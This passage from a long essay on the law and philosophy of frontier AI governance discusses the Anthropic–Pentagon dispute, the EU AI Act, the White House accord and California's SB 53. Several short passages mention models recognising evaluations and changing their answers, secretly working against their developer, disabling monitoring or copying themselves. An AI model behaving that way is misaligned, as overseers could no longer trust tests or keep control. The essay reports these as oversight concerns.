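Developers can also object to making disclosures. Under *Zauderer* (1985), the government may usually require a business to state plain and uncontroversial facts about what it sells. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), however, an appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and handle hate speech and misinformation, because those parts forced them to express opinions on contested subjects. A duty to report that a model escaped from a test on a certain date would probably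 survive a legal challenge. It would be easier to challenge a requirement that developers publish their view of how likely a model is to cause a disaster, though that might be more useful to the public.

### Secrets, searches and a right to compute

In December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI sued California over a law that requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. xAI argued that the law forced it to speak and took its property, in the form of trade secrets. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued.

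The main precedent on trade secrets is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property, and that the government may owe compensation if it discloses them after promising confidentiality. But a company that hands over data knowing that the law permits disclosure cannot claim compensation. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), an appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish the ingredients of each cigarette brand. An AI regulator can avoid most of these disputes by inspecting training methods in confidence and publishing only its conclusions about safety.

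Inspectors also need the owner's permission or a warrant to enter. Under *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), workplace safety inspectors can get a warrant without suspecting a crime if they show that they chose the site under a neutral inspection plan. They don't need a warrant for a few closely regulated businesses, such as gun dealers and mines. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court refused to extend this exception to hotels, and held that a hotel must be able to seek review before it hands its guest register to the police. A developer could claim the same chance to object, which would add little delay if a judge were always available. Even if a developer lets inspectors in, it cannot waive its users' claim to privacy.

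Montana has gone further than the federal courts. Its Right to Compute Act, signed in April 2025, protects the private ownership and use of computing resources for lawful purposes. State and local government may impose only restrictions that are demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The Act in effect gives a data centre some of the protection that the Constitution gives a newspaper, and it requires the state to justify a restriction before imposing it, as libertarians think it should. In Hohfeld's terms, however, the immunity is limited, because Montana's legislature can repeal the Act and a federal statute licensing large training runs would override it.

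### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The most important test of these limits so far began as a disagreement over a contract. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the history, which is mostly undisputed. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The terms allowed them to use it for foreign intelligence analysis and even offensive cyber operations, but prohibited its use for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

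In autumn 2025 the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous killing and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for the first, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible. It also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

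On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month transition for some. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

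The department followed with the formal paperwork on 3 March, under two statutes that let it exclude risky suppliers. The next day, the official whose memo justified the designation emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Because disputes under the two statutes go to different courts, Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March.

In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* quotes her as saying that if the department was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude". On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims and made the block permanent. But in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused in April to suspend the second designation, and on 25 September upheld it by two votes to one.

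The courts were interpreting different definitions of a supply-chain risk. The statute in the California case covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and Lin held that a supplier who openly insists on contract terms is not a saboteur. The other statute, from 2018, applies to "any person" who may "otherwise manipulate" a product. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority thought Anthropic did this when it trained Claude to refuse certain tasks, whatever its motive. In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson thought Congress had meant to stop threats such as foreign sabotage, not an American company that openly builds in safety restrictions.

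The two rulings are much harder to reconcile on the constitutional questions. Lin found that the government was punishing Anthropic for criticising it, since officials had complained in their own statements and memo about the company's "arrogance" and its conduct in the press. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the D.C. Circuit agreed that Anthropic had engaged in protected speech but found no causal link between that speech and the department's action, which it attributed to failed negotiations.

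Lin and the D.C. Circuit also disagreed about whether Anthropic should have had a hearing first. Lin held that the government must give a domestic company notice and a chance to reply before labeling it a security risk, unless there is real urgency. The D.C. Circuit found that the approaching war with Iran, which began within days of the dispute, made the matter urgent enough, and noted that Anthropic was able to respond afterwards.

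Both statutes contain a version of the necessity test, which requires the secretary to find that "less intrusive measures" are not reasonably available. In the California case, Hegseth stated this conclusion without giving reasons, and Lin held that this was not enough. The D.C. Circuit quickly dismissed the same complaint under the other statute. Lin's approach seems better, because a requirement to consider less intrusive measures does nothing if an official can meet it by copying the words of the statute.

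Lin's ruling blocks the wider ban, but the department can still exclude Claude from its systems and from contractors' work for it. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. No decision on the request had appeared by early December.

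### Who decides matters of defence

The government mainly argues that elected leaders and the officials they appoint should decide how the armed forces fight. A company's executives are not accountable to voters, and soldiers could die if a model refuses an instruction in combat. According to the department, Anthropic suggested in December 2025 that officials could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to its limits. An Anthropic executive had also questioned the use of Claude in one military operation, although Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection to it.

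The D.C. Circuit found these worries reasonable. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports the majority's concern that a "critical defense system" relying on Claude might "fail to engage" when needed. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that courts may review national security decisions but argues that Lin gave this uncertainty too little weight.

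Much of this is right, and Kant's theory supports it. A private company has no authority to set limits on lawful military operations for a whole country. The department may insist on a supplier that accepts its terms, and Lin said so too.

But refusing to sell something is different from governing. Anthropic's refusal left the department free to buy from other companies, and Hegseth himself had said there were many. The refusal would be more troubling if Anthropic were the only possible supplier. Congress could then consider compelling it to supply Claude, with compensation and court review. If Americans want a limit on AI surveillance that does not depend on a supplier's conscience, Congress would have to enact it.

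Hegseth's order to contractors is the hardest part to defend. It would have stopped a company that sold boots to the army from using Claude to answer its customers' emails. The government conceded in court that no statute authorised this, so the order fails the test of legal authorisation and the question of balance does not arise. Removing Claude from weapons systems is much easier to justify, but even there, the department could have ended its own contracts and used ordinary procurement rules for its contractors. The department argued that those rules would not deal adequately with Anthropic as a subcontractor, but this problem does not appear in the memo supporting the designation.

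The dispute also matters for safety. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a brief in which 17 former officials argue that developers will avoid building safeguards if a safeguard the department dislikes can lead to a designation. If a government wants developers to refuse dangerous requests from the public, it has a reason to let them say openly what their models will not do.

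### Whether hearings cause dangerous delay

Someone worried about catastrophe may think that these protections favour the developers. An agency can spend more than a year writing a rule, and a company with expensive lawyers can then challenge it for several more years. If a training run takes 100 days and a lawsuit takes 200, a developer that is allowed to keep training during the lawsuit finishes the run even if it eventually loses the case.

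This is a good objection to automatically suspending safety orders whenever a company appeals, but a weaker one to hearings. A court can hear a company without suspending the government's order. In Washington, the exclusion stayed in force throughout the case, and in California, Anthropic obtained its first ruling 17 days after it sued.

American law adjusts the timing of a hearing to the circumstances. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a court weighs the private interest at stake, the risk of a mistake, how much a better procedure would reduce that risk, and the burden that procedure would place on the government. Officials may freeze a suspected terrorist group's money without warning because the group could otherwise move it. A regulator that suspects a developer of planning to copy a dangerous model to another country could act without notice for the same reason.

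Hearings also prevent mistakes. The department claimed in a memo that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the company could not access a model once the department had deployed it, and the government later abandoned its claim. One meeting with Anthropic's engineers could have corrected this mistake. A safety regulator could make a similar one by demanding a safeguard that does not work and overlooking one that does.

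### Emergency powers

Some dangers require action in less than 17 days. If a model is copying itself onto other companies' computers, a regulator should be able to order a shutdown within the hour. The difficulty is keeping regulators from using this power routinely.

The general US law on emergencies is a poor model. A national emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, but presidents have renewed one over Iran ever since it was declared in 1979. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 is stricter. Emergency regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case, although ministers can make new ones.

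American aviation law is a closer model for AI regulation because it deals with orders to particular companies. The Federal Aviation Administration can suspend an airline's certificate immediately if safety requires it. The airline then has 48 hours to ask a separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, to review whether there is an emergency. The board must rule on that question within five days and decide the whole appeal within 60. The suspension stays in effect during the appeal unless the board finds that there was no emergency.

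Later review does little good if judges cannot see the evidence or will not question it. In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court accepted the army's claim that military necessity justified excluding Japanese Americans from the West Coast. After researchers discovered that the government had withheld intelligence reports contradicting the army, a federal judge overturned Fred Korematsu's conviction in 1983, but this was too late to help the people who had lost their homes.

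An emergency power over AI could follow the aviation model. The statute would list the events that trigger it, such as a model's escape or the theft of its weights. The regulator could stop the work at once, but the order would lapse after 14 days unless a judge extended it. The judge would have independent technical advisers and access to any secret evidence. Fourteen idle days would cost the developer in the earlier example $67 million, which the state could repay if officials had no reasonable basis for the order. To keep a company stopped for months, the regulator would have to use its ordinary powers and prove its case at a full hearing.

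## How a right changes on its way into an institution

The rule that an emergency order lapses after 14 days protects a developer only if a judge has time to hear the case, understands the evidence and is willing to refuse the government. An official might call such a rule fine in theory but useless in practice. Kant defended his views on morality, the state and international relations against this common saying in his 1793 essay *Theory and Practice*.

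Kant defines a theory as a set of general rules, and practice as pursuing an end according to such rules. He admits that there can be a gap between them. A doctor may know all the medicine in the textbooks and still fail to recognise a patient's illness. Such a doctor lacks judgment, the ability to tell whether a case falls under a rule. More rules cannot supply it because, as *Kant on Moral Feeling and Practical Judgment* explains, the doctor would then need rules for applying those rules, and so on without end. People can improve their judgment only by using it.

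Sometimes the theory is incomplete. When shells don't land where the mathematics predicts, Kant thinks the gunner should add air resistance to the calculation rather than give up on mathematics.

Kant objects most strongly to the saying that something may be true in theory but not work in practice when people apply it to duties. If a gunner's shells miss, something was wrong with the theory, but if regulators routinely skip hearings, that does not show that they owe nobody a hearing. Kant is right about the duty, but we have to learn from experience, as in gunnery, whether a particular institution is a good way to carry it out.

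August Wilhelm Rehberg, a conservative official in Hanover, replied a few months later in *On the relationship between theory and practice* (1794, translated in 2020). He objected that Kant's principles were too general to produce the laws of any actual state, which also depend on custom and agreement. Kant can accept much of this, since he leaves the content of most laws to a legislature. But where custom conflicts with equality, as with the hereditary privileges of nobles, he thinks custom has to give way.

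### Why principles and institutions come apart

When an institution fails to protect a right, there are at least five possible reasons, and they call for different remedies.

The principle may be too general to settle what to do. O'Neill's *Principles, practical judgement and institutions* (2009) describes a division between philosophers who look for principles of justice and writers on ethics who distrust principles and rules. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *From Principles to Practice*, O'Neill herself holds that principles rule out certain kinds of action without specifying a single act. For instance, there are many ways to keep a promise. *Power of Example* adds that even very detailed principles never fully determine what someone should do.

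Kant's objection to unilateral judgment rules out a risk limit that a developer's directors set by themselves, but it does not determine which public rule should replace that limit. Someone has to choose the rule, and they need separate authority to do so.

An institution may also lack the legal power to do what the principle requires. In 2000 the European Union's Court of Justice struck down a directive that banned most tobacco advertising. Nobody disputed that smoking kills people, but the EU had relied on its power to regulate the internal market (trade among its member states), and the court held that this was not a general power to regulate. The court later upheld a narrower ban on advertisements in newspapers and other media that cross borders.

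Officials who have a power may also have reasons not to use it. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX as safe. After two crashes killed 346 people, congressional investigators reported in 2020 that some of these employees had known about problems and not told the agency.

Officials sometimes can't easily measure what a principle protects, so they measure something else. Volkswagen fitted millions of diesel cars with software that detected laboratory emissions tests and fully controlled pollution only during them. The cars passed the tests, but people living near roads still breathed the excess fumes. AI safety tests have a similar weakness, because a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

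A principle may also assume that other people comply with it. Rawls worked out his principles for a society in which nearly everyone does. When a careful developer lacks the assurance Kant asked for, that others will comply too, an enforcer will help it in a way that a clearer principle will not.

Reformers can easily address the wrong cause. More detailed rules don't remove the conflict of interest of an inspector who hopes to work for the company, and making inspectors more independent doesn't help them measure a risk that nobody knows how to measure.

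### Comparing flawed institutions

Since every available institution has some of these defects, a legislator needs a way to compare institutions. Amartya Sen, an Indian economist and philosopher, argued in *The Idea of Justice* (2009) that a description of perfectly just institutions is neither necessary nor sufficient for this. It isn't necessary because people can compare the heights of two mountains without knowing that Everest is the highest. It isn't sufficient because the option that most resembles the ideal may not be the best one available. Someone who prefers red wine to white may still prefer white to a mixture of the two, even though the mixture is more like red.

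Suppose a legislature can pass only one of two laws. The first creates a public register of safety audits but no penalties. The second creates confidential inspections by an agency that can impose fines. A good arrangement would have both publicity and enforcement, but each law provides only one. Counting how many of the five tests each law passes would not show which protects people better. For example, if developers could choose lenient auditors, the register might even do harm by reassuring customers about dangerous models.

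Sen also points out that people who disagree about the ideal can agree on a comparison. A Kantian and a libertarian disagree about licensing, but both would prefer inspections under a published law to secret orders from a minister.

The philosopher A. John Simmons replied that someone who always picks the better of two nearby options may get stuck with one that is better than those near it but not the best overall. A voluntary code might be better than no rules, but legislators might then treat it as a reason not to pass a law. Sen's method still seems right for choosing this year's law, if legislators also consider what each option would make harder later.

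### A job applicant in European law

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, shows how several of these causes can change a single right. Suppose recruiters across Europe use a frontier model to rank job applicants, and the model marks down people with foreign names. A nurse misses out on a job she would otherwise have got. The table traces her right not to be discriminated against from the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights to the Commission, the EU's executive, which enforces the rules on frontier models.

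| Stage | Kept | Narrowed | Dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Charter | Everyone's right to equal treatment and to a court | Binds EU bodies, and governments when they apply EU law | A general duty on companies |
| The AI Act's legal basis | Rights as an aim of the law | Duties depend on supplying AI in the EU | Most research and testing before release |
| The definition of systemic risk | Fundamental rights, by name | Only large-scale effects of the most advanced models | The individual holder |
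| The Code of Practice | Rights as a type of risk to consider | Four listed risks that every signatory must assess | Discrimination as a listed risk |
| Enforcement | Orders and large fines | Only the Commission can enforce the duties on models | Compensation for the victim |

The Charter has some effect between private parties. In *Egenberger* (2018), the Court of Justice let a job applicant rely on it against a church organisation that had turned her down. The nurse has more direct protection under older EU anti-discrimination laws, which bind employers. If she can show facts that suggest discrimination, her employer has to prove there was none. The AI Act leaves those laws in place, so she keeps her claim against the employer, but she has no claim against the developer whose model ranked her.

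The Charter gives the EU no new power to legislate. A treaty article lets the EU make laws against discrimination, but only if every government agrees. The AI Act is therefore based mainly on Article 114 of the EU's treaty, the internal market power at issue in the tobacco case, which does not require unanimity. Some of the Act's rules on biometric identification are based on a separate power over data protection.

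Because of this basis, lawmakers wrote most of the protections as conditions for supplying AI in the EU. A developer that releases one of the most advanced models there must also assess dangers that arise during the model's development. But the Act probably does not apply to a hacking test on a model that the developer never releases.

But the legal basis only partly explains what happened to the right. The Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms, rests on the same article as the AI Act. Allison-Hope, Kelley and colleagues (2025), in *Ten Insights From Other Domains That Inform Responsible AI Frameworks*, note that the Digital Services Act requires companies to assess their risks using the Charter as a reference point. The AI Act could have required the same of model developers just as explicitly.

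The EU AI Act reserves its strictest duties for models with "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations has such risk. A systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale through the products that use the model. Harm to fundamental rights counts, as does harm to public health, safety, public security and society as a whole.

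Under this definition, one nurse's rejection is not a systemic risk, though ten thousand rejections might be. Even then, the developer could argue that much weaker models have the same bias, so the risk does not come from advanced capabilities. The list also separates rights from health and safety. Allison-Hope and colleagues criticise a similar list in the Digital Services Act for duplication, because human rights already include a right to health.

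O'Neill distinguishes theories that start with what agents must do from those that start with what the recipients of action are owed. The Charter starts with recipients, and the AI Act turns their rights into duties for companies. This is an improvement in one respect, because it identifies who has to act. But the developer owes these duties to the public authorities, so the nurse cannot insist that it perform them.

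The Act's separate rules on "high-risk" uses of AI, which include recruitment, are more relevant to her situation. They would let her ask the employer to explain the system's role in the decision, but they do not yet apply.

Developers can show that they meet the duties on systemic risk by following the Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which independent experts drafted with about 1,000 participants. The Commission published it in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. A company that does not sign must show that it complies in another way.

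Every developer that signs the Code's safety chapter must assess four risks from its most advanced models: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over the model; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but it decides for itself whether there are any. The first draft, in November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk.

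There is a reasonable case for the shorter list. Testers can check whether a model on its own helps someone design a pathogen, whereas bias in hiring depends a good deal on the employer's software and instructions. The four listed risks also threaten people's rights, above all the right to life. It is harder to defend letting each signatory write its own criteria for how much risk is acceptable. The Commission can question these criteria, but the developer still proposes the limit on the risk that the public will face.

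Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to enforce the duties on model developers. It can demand documents, test a model, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer can respond to the Commission's findings before the Commission imposes a fine, and can challenge the fine in the Court of Justice.

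The nurse has much less. Companies that build products on a model have an express right to complain to the Commission about its developer. The nurse can complain to a national authority, but that authority cannot enforce the duties on models. The Act also gives her no compensation. In 2025 the Commission withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability. New EU rules on defective products cover software, but they compensate people for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for discrimination.

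Limited legal power partly explains why the duties depend on supplying AI in the EU, and difficulties of measurement partly explain why the Code's list is short. Neither explains why the nurse has no claim against the developer, which was largely a political choice. The EU used its internal market power to adopt the new product rules, which let injured people sue manufacturers, so this power does allow some individual claims.

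### A study of Kantian language

Hasib and Eko (2026), in *Between Duty and Discipline*, reach a more sweeping conclusion about the AI Act. They compared its 123 pages with *Governing AI for Humanity*, a 72-page report that a United Nations advisory body published in 2024. They coded both texts line by line, using categories from Kant's ethics and from what they call techno-governmentality, which extends the French philosopher Michel Foucault's idea that power works by steering how people behave.

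They found Kantian language in both documents. The Act bans manipulative AI and requires people who publish deepfakes to disclose that they are artificial. The UN report rejects letting AI decide whom to kill. But both also rely on classifying and measuring risks. The Act, for example, allows some live facial recognition even though, according to its preamble, this can make people feel constantly watched and deter them from assembling.

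Hasib and Eko conclude that such methods often override the Kantian commitments. In their view, the Act turns rights into conditions for entering a market, relies on companies to assess their own high-risk systems, and leaves value judgments to technical experts. They want the affected public to decide which risks are acceptable.

That recommendation is close to Kant's argument for a representative legislature, and their concern about self-assessment also applies to the Code of Practice. The rest of the argument is less convincing. They submitted the article in January 2026, before the Commission could enforce the duties on models, and reading two texts cannot show how officials will use their powers. They report neither code counts nor a measure of agreement between coders. They also treat transparency and accountability as signs of both theories, so finding these in a document is not evidence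 of a conflict. They do not discuss the rules on general-purpose models, which matter most to frontier developers.

One of their examples seems to count against their claim. They cite a passage about AI systems that decide who gets welfare payments as evidence that the Act sorts people by risk and worthiness. But the passage explains why such systems need stricter rules, so the Act is classifying AI systems there, not the people who apply for help.

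The study also relies on the *Groundwork*, where Kant asks whether people act from duty and treat others as ends. Hasib and Eko argue that nobody fully controls a system that learns, so nobody can coherently take the blame for what it does, and strict Kantian duties become impossible to fulfil. This may be a problem for judging someone's character, but it is less of a problem for the Doctrine of Right, whose duties do not depend on motives. In Kant's example of the stolen cloak, the court assigns the loss without blaming the owner or the borrower. A legislature can similarly make a developer pay for harm that none of its engineers foresaw.

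Managing risks by category also need not treat people merely as means. A lower speed limit near schools rests on accident statistics, but it does not use the children for anyone else's purposes. Classification wrongs someone when officials use it against her without giving her a chance to answer, as when an agency stops a woman's benefits because people with similar records have often committed fraud. Hearings, published criteria and appeals address that wrong more directly than giving up statistics would.

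### Lists of principles

The AI Act at least created duties and an enforcer. Most statements of AI principles create neither, and Yilma (2025) argues in *From Principles to Process* that they may soon be forgotten. In January 2024, AlgorithmWatch's inventory listed 173 sets of AI guidelines, whose publishers had rarely responded to one another. Surveys of such guidelines had found none from Africa or Latin America.

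Yilma compares these lists with the "internet bills of rights" that campaigners and some governments wrote over the previous two decades. Many appeared after 2013, when Edward Snowden, a former contractor at the US National Security Agency, revealed mass surveillance by the United States and its allies. Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the web, called for a digital Magna Carta. The campaign produced a Contract for the Web in 2019, which now receives little attention. Brazil passed a law on internet rights, but most of the documents had no institution to support them, and their supporters moved on to other causes.

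The internet documents were better than the lists of AI principles in some ways. They divided the right to privacy into more specific rights, such as a right to use encryption, and often placed duties directly on companies. AI principles tend to be vaguer, and Yilma warns that companies will choose which principles to build into their products and define words such as "fairness" to suit themselves.

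"Fairness" has incompatible meanings. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for jobs, and 40 of the men and 20 of the women are qualified. If a model recommends exactly the qualified applicants, it recommends men at twice the rate of women. If it recommends both at the same rate, it must pass over some qualified men, recommend some unqualified women, or both. A developer can satisfy a principle of fairness with either model by choosing the definition that fits it.

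The usual defence of vague principles is that they let people agree before settling the details. Cass Sunstein calls such compromises incompletely theorised agreements and thinks constitutions depend on them. Governments that disagree about the two meanings of fairness in hiring can still agree to ban unfair hiring systems and set up a body to apply the ban. If they had to choose a definition first, they might not reach any agreement.

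Yilma gives some evidence for this defence. The EU published broad ethics guidelines in 2019, proposed the AI Act in 2021 and had a binding law by 2024. On this account, the guidelines were a temporary stage before legislation. The Contract for the Web was equally vague but led to no comparable law. Vagueness therefore seems acceptable where a body with authority is likely to settle the details fairly soon, and much less acceptable where only the companies are left to settle them.

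Yilma would give the task of clarifying AI principles to a global institutional process, perhaps under UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, or the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Either could help governments decide which meanings they share. But neither can make a company comply, and the OECD has no African members, so it would do little to include the voices that Yilma says are missing.

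Allison-Hope and colleagues, four of whom worked at Google, suggest instead that laws should generally set broad aims and require companies to assess their risks, while voluntary industry standards deal with most specific problems, because companies can update standards more easily. That is sensible for a technical question such as how to label artificial images, but it is a poor way to choose between the two meanings of fairness, because the companies writing the standard would be deciding which applicants lose.

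## Present and proposed institutions tested against the principles

Frontier AI developers in the United States write most of their own safety rules, although outside evaluators, the White House and several state governments now play some part. The five tests derived from Kant (legal authorisation, reciprocity, independent adjudication, enforceability and publicity) apply to each of these arrangements. Using them means finding out who makes a rule, who decides whether a company has broken it, what happens if it has, and what the public can see.

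### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, Anthropic promised to stop training more capable models, or to delay their release, whenever its safeguards fell behind what the models could do. The policy was an early example of the safety policies that most large developers now publish. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, removed this promise. If Anthropic lacks a significant lead over its competitors, it no longer commits to pausing. Instead, it publishes roadmaps of its planned safeguards and reports on the risks of its models.

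Anthropic writes the policy, judges its own compliance and can revise the text at any time. In May 2025 it made changes that outside observers thought weakened several commitments. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) notes that no outside body could object, demand a justification or impose a penalty. The policy therefore fails the tests of authorisation, reciprocity, adjudication and enforceability.

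Although the February revision leaves the public less protected, it helps the policy pass the publicity test, because customers, regulators and rivals can now read under what conditions Anthropic would not pause.

Kant's argument about assurance gives Anthropic a partial defence, since the company has no guarantee that its rivals would pause too. But this defence supports a conditional pledge to pause when competitors do and a law that binds all developers, rather than leaving the decision to each company. The revision also breached no duty to any particular person, because the public never had a claim-right to the pause. In Hohfeld's terms, Anthropic had kept the power to release itself from its promise.

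### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. On 16 November OpenAI signed its first agreements, with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, four organisations that test or analyse AI models. Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, approves of the choice of evaluators but thinks the terms fall short of Altman's promise, because the evaluators get only some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use. He also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers find the conditions unacceptable.

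Apollo will send a team of six to OpenAI for four months to look for evidence that models could secretly work against the company. The team will examine whether training encouraged this behaviour, whether demanding tests bring it out, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether OpenAI would detect the reasoning behind it. This is better than testing a finished model from outside, because a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test may still leave signs of misbehaviour in its training records or everyday work. Rost cites research in which models recognised evaluations with up to 80% accuracy, and notes that they then adjust their answers.

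Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so, which is valuable because readers will at least know where evidence is missing.

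The evaluators are more independent than OpenAI's staff, but OpenAI chose them, and their access depends on contracts that it does not have to renew. They also cannot give OpenAI orders, so if Apollo found that a model had tried to disable its monitoring, OpenAI could keep training it. A legislature could correct much of this by requiring evaluators to give a regulator the unredacted report. This would give the regulator evidence to act on while letting OpenAI keep its trade secrets.

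### The White House accord

The accord of 29 September 2026 covers more companies. President Trump signed it with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company promises to monitor its models during training and use, to have an internal team check that the monitoring works, to bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and to appoint an independent board committee to see that problems are fixed. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes much of the text, which also commits the companies to meet and establish common standards.

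On 3 December, administration officials and the companies agreed on a timetable. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company is to form the internal team and hire an auditor by the end of December. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards, and it will aim to have held its board committee's first meeting.

The President signed the accord, but it is not law. Congress has not voted on it, and the text says only that it "may make sense to codify these steps". Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that Trump described the approach as "self-policing". Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not name a common auditor or a single method of testing. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor, who may hope to be hired again, so the accord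 only partly passes the test of independent adjudication.

Reciprocity is also doubtful. The six companies accept the same four layers of control, but they will write the standards without smaller competitors or the public. Yet voluntary commitments can shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that never signed, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). In a negligence case, for example, a court might compare a small developer's precautions with those of the six.

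A signatory might defend itself by arguing that it was careful because it followed the same standards as its rivals. American courts treat industry practice as evidence of reasonable care but not as proof. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for failing to carry working radios, although most of the industry did not supply them. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry may be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. Strict standards in the accord could therefore help injured people, and even lax standards would not necessarily defeat their claims.

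Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) finds that the accord has no formal mechanism to make companies keep their promises, although Trump called it "morally binding". The firm also describes an investigation by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, into possible unfair or deceptive practices at several AI companies. The FTC could probably treat a company's false claim to have hired an auditor as deception, but openly withdrawing from the accord would not be deceptive.

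The accord does better on publicity than the government's scheme for early access to models. Anyone can read the accord, while Nolan (2026) reported in August, in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, that officials were not publishing the rules for frontier models. However, none of the accord's four layers requires the companies to publish their auditors' findings, so the public may never learn whether the controls work.

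### Whether companies keep such promises

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) scored each company's public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over 50%. For the commitment to protect model weights from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

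These figures measure what outsiders can verify, so a zero does not prove that a company broke its promise. A company may protect its weights well and say little, partly because a detailed account could help thieves. But the public cannot distinguish that company from one that did nothing. The scores are therefore better evidence that commitments need verification than that the companies are dishonest.

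At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, later joined by a few others, made a promise that was easier to check when they agreed to publish safety policies by February 2025. METR counted 12 companies with such policies by the end of 2025. That count doesn't measure the policies' quality. Rost cites METR's finding that the policies differ substantially and share no threshold for dangerous capabilities.

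Scorecards of this kind can also miss promises that companies withdraw. A study that scored Anthropic in 2025 would have given it credit for the pledge to pause, and one that scored the new policy would find no breach, because the pledge is gone. Anyone measuring whether voluntary commitments work should record which ones companies have withdrawn as well as which they have broken.

### State laws

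California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives some of these promises legal effect. Developers that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The state's attorney general can ask a court for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for a federal law, identifies requirements shared by these two laws and Illinois's SB 315.

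A legislature made SB 53 and a court decides whether a developer has broken it, which is a great improvement on a company's own policy. But the law lets each developer decide how much risk is acceptable. A developer can also rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. If a framework includes a pledge to pause, California could therefore fine the developer for breaking the pledge but not for deleting it. The law only partly passes the test of authorisation, because the developer's directors still set the limit on the risk that the public bears.

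The penalties are small for companies of this size. One million dollars would rent the 100,000 chips in the earlier training example for five hours. A developer that saved a week by skipping a test would gain far more than the penalty took away, unless the violation damaged its reputation or led to lawsuits. SB 53 provides for reports but, as Rost observes, gives the state no authority over releases.

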